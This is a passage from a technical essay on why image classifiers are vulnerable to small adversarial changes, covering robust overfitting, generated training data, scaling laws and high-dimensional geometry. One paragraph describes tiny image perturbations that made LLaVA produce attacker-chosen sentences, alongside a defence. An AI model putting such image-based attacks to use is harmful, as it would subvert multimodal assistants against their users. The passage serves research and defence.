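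Robust accuracy on ImageNet rose from 0.0% to 52.4% at 2/255, and to 33.3% at 4/255. On CIFAR-10, which the extra training did not use, it rose to 57.3% at 2/255. The extra training also lowered ordinary accuracy, from 74.9% to 70.4% on ImageNet and from 95.2% to 77.7% on CIFAR-10.

This is hard to reconcile with the fourth premise. The extra training added only 0.3% to the number of images and no information about what they show. Its main contribution was a new goal, that small changes shouldn't matter. CLIP's complete lack of robustness before that training therefore can't be explained by 400 million images being far too few. Those images may well have been necessary for the improvement, and more data might reduce the errors that remain.

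### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can overfit its training data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tracked its robust error on test images. After 100 passes through the data they reduced the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, and the robust error at 8/255 soon dropped to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the network kept improving on altered versions of its training images. Rice and colleagues named this *robust overfitting*. Standard training rarely shows this effect, and people usually train for as long as they can.

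The same thing happened on other collections:

| Collection | Size of attack | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Changing the size of the network didn't prevent it. Neither penalties on large weights nor the usual ways of varying the training images worked better than *early stopping*, which means keeping the network from the moment when it was most robust. With early stopping, plain adversarial training did as well as TRADES, the more elaborate method that had seemed a clear advance. (Rice and colleagues picked the stopping point by looking at test results, which flatters the lowest errors slightly.)

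Extra unlabelled data was the only remedy that sometimes beat early stopping, although its results varied widely from one epoch to the next. This is consistent with a shortage of samples, which typically produces a gap between training and test performance like the one Schmidt and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. But early stopping reduces error by 8 percentage points without any new images, and the remaining 43% error could have other causes.

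### Added photographs and generated ones

The RobustBench leaderboard allows a fairly clean test of extra photographs. It lists two networks of the same large design from the 2020 paper *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. The one trained only on CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of 57.14% at 8/255, and the one also trained on images from outside that dataset has 65.87%.

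From 2021 on, most of the gains came from artificial images. Researchers train a *diffusion model*, a program that turns random noise into a picture step by step, and use it to produce millions of new training examples. The leaderboard includes results for networks with about 11, 36 and 267 million weights. The first row of the table below comes from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, the second from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), and the last two from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023).

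| Generated images | 11 million weights | 36 million weights | 267 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 56.66% | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| 100 million | 58.50% | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| 20 million, better generator | – | 67.31% | – |
| 50 million, better generator | – | – | 70.69% |

In each of the first two rows, the largest network scores about 7.5 points higher than the smallest. Going from 1 million to 100 million images adds only 2 to 3 points, though the papers also differ in other details of training. The quality of the images seems to matter more than their number, since Wang and colleagues gained about 4 points for the middle network with a fifth as many images.

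Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied the data while keeping the network and the length of training fixed. A vision transformer's robust accuracy against one standard attack was 56.85% when trained on only the original CIFAR-10 images and 73.56% when trained on only generated images. Some of that difference is probably due to robust overfitting, because they didn't use early stopping and the network trained on only the 50,000 original images saw each one many times.

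They also kept the 50 million generated images fixed and varied the network's size and training length, this time measuring robust accuracy with AutoAttack. Their smaller transformer reached 71.31%. A larger one reached 72.17% after the same number of passes, and the smaller one reached 72.52% when it trained three times as long. Judging by the training speeds they report, these two changes took about the same amount of computing, so a larger network had no advantage over longer training. The larger network reached 74.97% with five times as many passes.

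A diffusion model can also help without supplying images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that adversarial training consistently improves when the classifier also learns to match the internal features of a diffusion model.

### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach could go. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted formulas to the results. For perfectly realistic images, their main formula for the loss on attacked test images is

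$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. Adding data to a small network therefore stops helping once the first term dominates, and enlarging a network that has too little data stops helping once the second term dominates. With good images, the most efficient way to use ten times as much computing is to make both the network and the dataset about three times as large.

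Using this rule, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a smaller network than Wang and colleagues had, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images. With the same amount of computing, it reached 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher. Bartoldson and colleagues' largest run used 300 million different generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and reached 73.71%.

The formula also includes image quality. With images from one of the better generators, it predicts a loss of 0.61 at 10²⁵ operations and 0.56 with unlimited resources. With perfectly realistic images, it predicts 0.53 and 0.48. At 10²⁵ operations, perfecting the images would therefore reduce the loss more than unlimited resources would.

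Even with perfect images, they predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. If data were scaled with computing according to the formula, such a run would need roughly 20 trillion images. This is a long extrapolation, to a billion times the computing used in their largest run.

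To look for the cause of the ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team classify the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. On average, the three got about 64% right. If people would also be right about the other 7,371 images, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images *invalid*, because the attack had made the object unrecognizable or turned it into something else. Without those, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

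People no longer judge an invalid image as they did the original, so it isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense. More data can't teach a network to label an image as a horse when people don't see a horse in it. But three colleagues are a small sample, and the attack targeted the network rather than the people, so the agreement between the two estimates of 90% may be partly luck. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured also allow a perfectly robust classifier of these images, so the ceiling isn't a mathematical limit, although such a classifier would have to disagree with people about the invalid images.

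### The best verified results

Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% was still the best verified result for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 on RobustBench in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also listed it first that June. Wu and colleagues report a higher figure, 74.97%, but it doesn't appear on the leaderboard. Independent testing can matter a great deal. The network in second place scored 75.28% on AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its design reduced that to 73.10%.

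Older figures need similar care. Carmon and colleagues reported 62.5% robust accuracy for their network with 500,000 extra images, but RobustBench's stronger attacks lowered this to 59.53%. Since then, robust accuracy has risen by 14 points, with larger networks, hundreds of times as many added images, better image generators and far more computing. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 89.69% to 93.68%, so extra resources have eased the conflict between robust and ordinary accuracy. But every robust CIFAR-10 network compared in *VanillaBench* (2026) was still less accurate on unaltered images than a standard network of the same design.

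Results on harder datasets are further behind. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is still the 42.66% that Wang and colleagues achieved in 2023. For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* reports 26% to 64% across robust models, under attacks half as large.

### Language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tests several families of language models on classification tasks such as recognizing spam. Without explicit safety training, the larger models were not consistently more robust. One family, Pythia, uses the same training text for every size, so its results reflect model size and not the amount of data.

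Once adversarial training began, larger models learned more robustness from each adversarial example than smaller ones did, although they needed more compute to reach the same level. The number of samples needed for robustness therefore depends on the model as well as the task. At every size studied, attackers gained more from additional compute than defenders did. The trend suggests that defenders could eventually gain the advantage with larger models and more adversarial training, but this is an extrapolation.

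Some language models also accept images, which attackers can alter. LLaVA, for example, processes images through CLIP. With the original CLIP, Schlarmann and colleagues made LLaVA produce a sentence of their choice in all 150 trials by changing a picture by at most 2/255. With a version of CLIP they had adversarially trained at 4/255, and without retraining the language model, they never succeeded, even with changes twice as large. The defence leaves LLaVA's text input as vulnerable as before.

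### The kind of shortage that more data relieves

Extra data clearly helps under adversarial training, but generated images make it harder to explain why. Wang and colleagues trained their generator only on CIFAR-10, so its images can't contain more information about the true labels than those 50,000 photographs and the generator's design provide. Even very crude images can help. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* fitted a simple bell-curve distribution to the pixels of each class, and training on a mix of random draws from it and real images improved robustness.

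The photographs must therefore have contained useful information that adversarial training did not extract. Sample complexity bounds assume a learner that extracts everything, so this gain doesn't make up for the kind of data shortage the theorem describes. The generator's design probably also builds in knowledge about images, such as the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. That knowledge narrows the target class, so a lower bound for the wider class no longer applies.

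The gains are also much too fast to be explained by the data shortage that the 2022 theorem describes. Going from 50,000 CIFAR-10 images to 300 million would lower the theorem's bound on the largest error by only about 0.3%. On RobustBench, robust error fell from 46.6% for the early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues to 26.3% for the best network of 2024. Larger networks and better methods account for part of that drop, but the controlled comparisons show that data contributed several points. This is closer to the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, where a moderate number of extra samples is enough.

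## Limits set by high dimension and by network size

More data has made adversarially trained networks more robust, but two lines of theory suggest that data might not be enough. First, in a space with many dimensions, even very rare errors can lie close to almost every input. Second, a network with too few parameters may have to be steep somewhere to fit its training data, and adding data then increases the steepness required.

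### Rare errors that are close to everything

Nearly all points on a high-dimensional sphere are close to the equator, whichever direction we call north. On an ordinary globe, about 60% of the surface is in the northern hemisphere or within 11 degrees of it. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, that share is more than 99.99%. If the sphere has radius 1, the squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√500, or 0.045.

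The same holds for any region that covers half the sphere. No such region has fewer points near it than a hemisphere does, by a theorem called the *isoperimetric inequality*. Mathematicians call this crowding *concentration of measure*.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, applied it to the errors of a classifier. Let μ be the share of the sphere that the classifier gets wrong. These errors are farthest from typical points when they form a single round cap around a pole, but in high dimension even a small cap extends almost to the equator. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is therefore at most about

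$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where d is again the number of inputs, and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. In 500 dimensions this gives the following limits:

| Share of inputs misclassified | Largest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.30 |
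| 1 in 10²⁰ | 0.41 |

Two random points on this sphere are about 1.41 apart, so all of these distances are fairly short. They also grow very slowly as μ falls, and doubling the first one requires reducing μ by a factor of about 6,000. The formula doesn't contain the network's design, its training method or the number of samples, so more data can help only by reducing μ. The bound does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors.

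### Fifty million training points

Gilmer and colleagues also tested networks on a task for which they could generate unlimited data. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere the point is on. The attack moves a point only along its own sphere, so the correct label never changes.

A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, made no errors on 20 million new points. The attack still found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, where the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. A change of 0.18 is still 18% of the input's length, much more than the single universal change of about 4% that is enough to fool image classifiers. With only two input dimensions, the same network made no errors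 on either circle after training on 100 points.

Concentration of measure explains only part of this result. A cap covering one ten-millionth of the inner sphere would be about 0.23 from a typical point. The network's error rate was probably about one in ten million or lower, so its errors were closer to typical points than the geometry requires.

A second network has neurons that square their inputs instead of applying ReLU, so the boundary between its two answers is an ellipsoid. It makes no errors if and only if all 500 coefficients of that ellipsoid lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points, all 500 were in this range, and the network had no adversarial examples. After training on one million points, it again made no errors on 20 million random inputs, but well over half of its coefficients were outside the range. The errors from these coefficients cancel out on a typical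 input, but an attacker can look for inputs where they don't.

A shortage of samples caused this second network's instability, and more samples removed it. The ReLU network stayed unstable even when trained on just as many points. Gilmer and colleagues also started the second network from a perfect solution and continued to train it. Its average loss kept falling, but adversarial examples had returned after 1,000 steps, because training minimizes the average loss even if the worst errors grow.

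The ReLU network's 50 million points contained far more information than the task requires. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that its method, which builds features from the distances between samples, gives a nearly perfect robust classifier for the two spheres from a modest amount of data. Two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and two on different spheres about 1.64, so these distances are enough to sort the samples into two groups.

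### Classes that fill the space

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a stronger theorem, which covers perfect classifiers too. Suppose that each input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and let U be the highest density of a class, compared with an even spread over all possible inputs. Take any class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the input space. A random member of that class is then either misclassified or within a straight-line distance ε of an input with a different label, with probability at least

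$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

Mahloujifar and colleagues reached a related conclusion in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018). *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) summarizes their result as showing that attacks can be unavoidable whenever the inputs are concentrated like points on a high-dimensional sphere. It adds that an attacker can find the necessary changes in reasonable computing time if the classifier's error rate isn't negligible.

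These theorems apply only if each class is spread over a large part of the input space. Shafahi and colleagues illustrate attacks on photographs with ε = 10, for which the formula gives a positive probability as long as U is below about 10²⁷⁵. If images have 150,528 values and a class is spread evenly over 99% of the range of each value, U is already about 10⁶⁵⁷, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it. Photographs of one kind of object must be far more concentrated than that, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

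The theorem is weaker still for attacks that limit the change to each value. With a limit of 8/255, the formula is negative even for U = 1, its smallest value. Shafahi and colleagues give a tighter version that can help when there are many classes. The theorem also counts an altered image as an adversarial example even if it has become a picture of something else. The image classes that Yang and colleagues measured are several times farther apart than the usual attacks can reach, so a robust classifier of those images exists.

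*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) raises the same objection, citing a proof that adversarial examples are avoidable if the classes are sufficiently localized. Shafahi and colleagues themselves conclude that the main cause of vulnerability is the distribution of the data rather than the number of dimensions. Dimension alone can't be the main cause, because we can add dimensions without making a classifier less robust. For example, enlarging a picture by copying each pixel into a block of four quadruples the number of dimensions, but a classifier can average each block and then proceed as before, and it will be exactly as robust to a given change per pixel.

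Gilmer and colleagues checked how much concentration matters for real images by looking for a small set of errors in MNIST that is far from most digits. They found one by cutting off the 1% of digits farthest out along the direction in which digits vary most. The average straight-line distance from a digit to this set is 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. So the geometry of MNIST would allow a network with about the same accuracy to be roughly five times as robust.

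They made a similar cut along a direction in which digits hardly vary. The resulting set contains only 0.01% of the digits, but the average distance from a digit to the set is just 0.084. All directions on the sphere are alike, but for digits the distance depends almost entirely on which directions a classifier's errors lie in. A classifier that relies on a direction with little variation can be accurate but very easy to fool, as in the earlier example with two Gaussian coordinates.

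### The law of robustness

Concentration of measure is also the basis of a result about network size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a network with p parameters that fits n training examples with d inputs each. They make three assumptions:

1. The labels are noisy. Even someone who knew the true rule would predict them with an average squared error of σ², which is greater than zero.
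2. The inputs satisfy *isoperimetry*, which means that any function with a limited Lipschitz constant is close to its average value at nearly all inputs. Points spread evenly over a sphere have this property, and the law also allows mixtures of a moderate number of such distributions.
3. A small change in the parameters changes the network's output by a limited amount, and the parameters are not astronomically large.

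If the network's average squared error on the training examples is at most σ² − ε, so that it fits part of the noise, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least on the order of

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Distances are straight-line distances, with the inputs scaled to a length of about 1.

The proof bounds the probability that one fixed function fits random data. Suppose a coin toss sets each label to +1 or −1, and the function has Lipschitz constant L. The function's average value is at least 1 away from one of the labels. By isoperimetry, the probability that the function comes close to that label at a random input is about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants. About half the examples have that label, so the probability that the function fits all n examples is about exp(−nd/L²).

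A network can compute many functions, and one of them might fit by chance. If we round the p parameters to a fine grid, as in the earlier argument about average error, there are N different functions, with log N about p up to logarithmic factors. The chance that any of them fits is at most N·exp(−nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L². Rearranging, L must be at least about √(nd/p).

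A simple construction shows that the law can hardly be improved when L is a constant. We put a smooth bump of height +1 or −1 around each training point, and together the bumps take about nd parameters to describe. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are so far apart that the bumps can be wide and gently sloped.

### Three networks and 50,000 images

For a numerical case, take 50,000 examples with 3,072 inputs each, the size of CIFAR-10, and suppose that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry in all 3,072 dimensions. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in widely used datasets are wrong. If the labels are +1 and −1, this gives σ² ≈ 0.13. A network that fits every label, including the wrong ones, has ε = σ², so the factor ε/σ is about 0.36. Leaving out the unknown constants and logarithms, we get:

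| Training examples | Parameters | Lipschitz constant at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 300,000 | 8.1 |
| 50,000 | 10 million | 1.4 |
| 500,000 | 10 million | 4.4 |

The last two rows show that, at a fixed network size, ten times as many examples raise the bound by a factor of √10, because the same number of parameters has to fit more noise. This contradicts the fourth premise, that too few samples make trained networks unstable. It also differs from the 2022 theorem, where every sample is exact and more samples can only narrow down the target.

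The effect is modest, though. A function with a Lipschitz constant of 8.1 can't go from 1 to 0 over a distance of less than 0.12, which is 12% of a typical input's length. With 10 million parameters, the law would allow a network that resists changes as large as 70% of that length. Real networks of that size are far less stable, so the law doesn't explain most of their instability.

The law also concerns only the function's steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. A typical test image could therefore be far from any steep region.

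The law applies only to networks that fit the noise in their labels, so the robustness gained from adversarial training on large generated datasets need not contradict it. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early, once the error reaches the noise level, can avoid the law, and they regard the experiments of Rice and colleagues as confirmation. Compressing a large robust network into a small one doesn't avoid the law, because the small network still has to fit the data with its own parameters.

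Bubeck and Sellke also compared the law with published experiments on MNIST, though they stressed that the comparison is highly speculative. They assumed that digits effectively vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions, so a smooth fit to 60,000 of them should need between 10⁶ and 10⁷ parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because networks were too small. The range of possible dimensions is so wide that these figures are a weak test of the law.

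### Without isoperimetry

Wu, Huang and Zhang dropped the assumption about the inputs and required only that they have length at most 1. The bound then becomes ε√(n/p), up to constant and logarithmic factors, without the factor √d. Under this weaker bound, a smooth fit might need only about as many parameters as there are examples. With 50,000 examples and 10 million parameters, √(n/p) is about 0.07, so the bound has no practical effect.

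Wu, Huang and Zhang also proved a bound that doesn't depend on the network. Any function that fits n noisy examples below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of ε·n^(1/d). As we add points to a space of limited size, they get closer together, and a function that fits different noise at neighbouring points has to be steep between them. They call this the "curse of big data" and suggest that a smaller training set may sometimes help.

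That advice has little relevance to images. With ε = 0.1 and only 20 input dimensions, the theorem implies a Lipschitz constant above 1 only after about 10⁷⁸ examples. With 3,072 dimensions, it takes about 10¹²⁰⁰⁰.

The same paper proves that too few samples can also be a problem. For every method that outputs a function with Lipschitz constant at most L, there is a distribution on which its expected squared error exceeds the noise level by at least ε (for ε up to 1/4) if

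$$n < \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2L}{1-2\varepsilon}\right)^{d}$$

With L = 1, ε = 0.1 and ten inputs, the bound is about 4,800 samples, and each additional input multiplies it by 2.5. Like the 2022 theorem, it is a worst-case bound that grows exponentially with the dimension, but it concerns average error and applies only to learners that must output a smooth function.

### From smoothness to robustness on new inputs

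The law of robustness connects a network's training error to its steepness, whereas robust error concerns new inputs under attack. Bubeck and Sellke called the relationship between the two a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) takes a first step by comparing the squared error under attack on the training examples with the same error on new examples, when an attacker can move each input up to a distance ρ.

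Suppose that a function with Lipschitz constant L fits the training examples with an average squared error of R. An attack can change its output by at most Lρ, so its error under attack on those examples is at most (√R + Lρ)². On new examples the error is at least σ², because nobody can predict the noise. The gap between the two is therefore at least

$$\sigma^2 - \left(\sqrt{R} + L\rho\right)^2$$

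With σ² = 0.13, a perfect fit and Lρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.12. This gap comes from fitting label noise, and the guaranteed gap is largest when Lρ is zero and the attacker can't change the output at all. A gap of this kind therefore doesn't in itself show that the function is easy to attack.

More and colleagues combine the gap with upper limits on how much smooth functions can overfit. Over the whole class of smooth functions, they again find that L grows at least like n^(1/d). When they restrict the class to functions with a small error under attack, the bound also depends on ρ, but it gives a guarantee only when ε exceeds a multiple of n^(−1/d). For 50,000 images with 3,072 inputs each, n^(−1/d) is 0.996, so this condition is very hard to meet. The number of parameters doesn't appear directly in the result. More and colleagues leave experiments to future work.

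### Tasks that need an enormous network

A network might also fail to be robust because no network of its size can compute a robust answer. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning Is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022), which More and colleagues cite, looks for the cause in this limited *expressive power*. Bubeck and Sellke mention another result of this kind, which doesn't assume noisy labels. If a class of functions can robustly fit any labels on every well-separated set of n inputs, its VC dimension must be at least on the order of nd.

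A task can require an enormous network for robustness even when ordinary accuracy is trivial to achieve. For example, suppose each input has 101 coordinates. The first 100 are each 0 or 1, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and we label each combination +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. The last coordinate is 0.01 times the label, so a classifier that reads only that coordinate is always right.

If an adversary can change every coordinate by up to 0.05, it can set the last coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to compute the label from the combination in the first 100 coordinates. Such a classifier exists, because rounding those coordinates recovers the combination. But the labels come from 2¹⁰⁰ coin tosses, so they have no pattern that a network could use. Counting the labellings that a class can produce shows that, for nearly all outcomes of the tosses, the class needs a VC dimension of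 at least 3.5 × 10²⁸ to be robustly right on three quarters of the inputs. The earlier bound on the VC dimension of ReLU networks implies that no network anyone could build would be large enough. However, a network of ordinary size can robustly fit 50,000 training examples.

In this example a larger network would not be enough either, because the learner can't infer the label of a combination it hasn't seen. The learner would need a sizeable share of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations as samples, whereas two samples with different labels are enough to find the threshold on the last coordinate. Robustness requires exponentially more samples than accuracy here, far more than the factor of about √d in the Gaussian model. The 2026 theorems on robust learning still hold, since any class that contains the robust classifiers for all these labellings has a VC dimension of 2¹⁰⁰ or more. But this task is hard because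 coin tosses determine the labels, whereas the labels of photographs follow patterns that people recognize even after small changes.

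## Instability that comes from random weights, gradient training and input features

A network can be unstable before it is trained. Training usually starts from random weights, and with these weights, a well-chosen change much shorter than the input can already flip the sign of the output. Any such change counts as adversarial here, since the network's answers aren't right or wrong yet. A shortage of samples can't cause this instability, because the network hasn't used any.

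A linear function is enough to see why. Let f(x) = w · x be a weighted sum of d inputs, and draw each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, so that w has a length of about 1. For a fixed input x, the d terms of the sum have random signs and largely cancel, which leaves f(x) with a typical size of ‖x‖/√d. An adversary who knows w can move x straight along it, and then nothing cancels. A move of length r changes f by r‖w‖, or about r. Relative to the input, the shortest move that brings f to zero therefore has a length of

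$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|\,\|x\|} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

This is about 3.6% for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and 0.26% for the 150,528 values in a typical CLIP input. A move in a random direction would have to be about as long as the input.

### Random networks are almost linear nearby

The same argument works for a network if its gradient hardly changes over the distance the adversary has to move. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves that this happens in random ReLU networks where each layer is much narrower than the one before. Following the gradient for a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output for most inputs from any distribution. The fragility therefore comes from the network, even on tasks that another classifier solves robustly.

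Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) removed the limit on width almost entirely for networks with one hidden layer in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. If the inputs are scaled to length √d, the output and its gradient both have a typical size of about 1. For a smooth activation function, moving the input one unit changes the gradient by only about 1/√d. A single gradient step of constant length, which is tiny compared with the input's length of √d, is therefore enough to flip the output's sign.

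With ReLU, the gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off, but a short step switches few neurons. At d = 150,528, a step of length 1 switches a given neuron with probability at most roughly 1%. The proof covers widths up to about exp(d^0.24), and it is an open question whether the result holds for widths exponential in d. Bubeck and colleagues also note that for ReLU the adversary can use one direction for all inputs, as in the universal perturbations that fool real image classifiers.

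*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to networks with any fixed number of layers. The change that flips the output's sign still has a relative length on the order of 1/√d, but the constant in front grows exponentially with depth. The result doesn't hold for unlimited depth, because a random network whose depth grows like a suitable power of d computes almost the same value for every input, so changing the input doesn't flip the sign.

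The proof of the theorem for deeper networks assumes widths far beyond practical sizes. The narrowest layer, counting the inputs as a layer, must have at least (Cℓ ln D)^(240ℓ) neurons, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, D is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. With one hidden layer and C = 1, this is about 10⁷⁸⁰ neurons. The evidence for deeper networks of ordinary size comes from experiments, in which Bubeck and colleagues found the effect. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* extends this work to convolutional networks.

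Trained networks aren't random, though, and they may lose this property. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with up to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST, with each image vector scaled to a length of 28. For most of 1,000 digits, they found an adversarial example within a few units of the original, while the theory for random networks suggests a distance of about one unit. The similar scale suggests that the theory may carry over to trained networks, but other causes could produce similar distances. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay almost linear.

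In a fully connected network, each gradient step adds a combination of training inputs to a neuron's first-layer weights. So if a pixel is black in every training image, as in the earlier example, its weights keep their random starting values however many images there are, unless a penalty shrinks them. In directions where the data vary, training can overwrite the random weights. Adversarial training also starts from random weights but produces much more robust networks, so the starting point alone can't explain why standard training leaves networks fragile.

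### Why gradient training can choose the fragile network

Many settings of the weights usually fit the same training data, and the training method has an *implicit bias*, a preference for some of these settings that no one specified. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) showed in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that this bias can lead to fragile networks even when robust ones fit the data equally well.

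Their simplest example has d training inputs with d coordinates each. For d = 10,000, each input has the value 100 in one coordinate and zero in all the others. The first 5,000 inputs are labeled +1 and the rest −1.

A robust network can assign one neuron to each input and subtract a constant from the neuron's weighted sum, so that the neuron switches on only near that input. If we leave out the constants and halve the weights, the network still outputs exactly +1 or −1 on every training input, but each input now lies at the threshold of all the other neurons. Adding 0.04 to each of the last 5,000 coordinates turns on 5,000 negative neurons, each with an output of 0.0004. Together they subtract 2 from the network's output, which changes +1 to −1.

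We can also merge the 5,000 positive neurons into one and the 5,000 negative neurons into another. The table compares the three networks after we rescale each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights to minimize the sum of their squares without changing the function.

| Network | Sum of squared parameters | Length of change that flips a label |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per input, with constants | 20,004 | at least 50 |
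| One neuron per input, without constants | 200 | at most 2.8 |
| Two merged neurons | 2.8 | at most 2.8 |

The sum of squares matters because of a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky about gradient descent with infinitely small steps and the usual classification losses. Once a ReLU network of this kind fits all the training labels well enough, its weights approach, up to scale, a solution to the problem of minimizing the sum of squared parameters while giving every training input an output with the correct sign and magnitude at least 1. The solution satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be the minimum itself. This problem doesn't include robustness, which in the example requires a much larger sum of squares.

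Vardi and colleagues proved that every network satisfying these conditions is fragile if the m training inputs are nearly perpendicular and both labels are common. The result holds for any width and any starting weights. A single change, with length on the order of 1/√m times that of an input, flips the output for every training input when it is added to the inputs in one class and subtracted from those in the other. The change is a rescaled sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Since it depends only on the data, it also carries over from one trained network to another.

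The bound gets worse with more samples, as long as the inputs stay nearly perpendicular. For random inputs, that condition limits the number of samples to about √d, where d is the input dimension. Vardi and colleagues ran experiments with d up to 1,000 and as many as d^1.5 samples, about 31,600 at the largest d. The same kind of change, much shorter than an input, still flipped at least 92% of the training examples. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. But the experiments used random labels and attacked only training examples, so they don't measure how a network behaves on new inputs from a task it has learned.

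### Clusters and new inputs

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies instability on new inputs. The data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length √d, and all inputs in a cluster share a label. With at least k(ln d)² samples, a trained network with one hidden layer classifies new inputs accurately. No method could do so with far fewer than k samples, because the data must include each cluster at least once. There is a robust network with one neuron per cluster, and flipping its answer takes an input change longer than √d/8. But if each label has a fixed share of the clusters, gradient training leads to a network whose answer flips on nearly all new inputs under some change on the order of √(d/k).

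The robust network responds to one cluster at a time, while the trained network is sensitive to all k cluster directions at once. An adversary can move the input a little in each direction, and the effects add up.

The bound on the adversary's change doesn't depend on the number of samples, although the theorem holds only within a range of sample sizes. With 10,000 input dimensions, perpendicular centres and a noise level of 0.01 per coordinate, the theorem allows up to 26 clusters. At 99% confidence, it then applies to any number of samples from about 2,200 to 54 million. The upper limit comes from the proof technique, and nothing suggests that trained networks become robust beyond it.

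A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is robust on such tight clusters, because an adversary would have to move an input a good part of the way to another cluster to change its label. The samples therefore contain enough information for a robust classifier, but gradient training doesn't produce one. This directly contradicts the fourth premise, that too few samples make trained networks unstable, though only for data of this kind and networks with one hidden layer.

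### A different activation function

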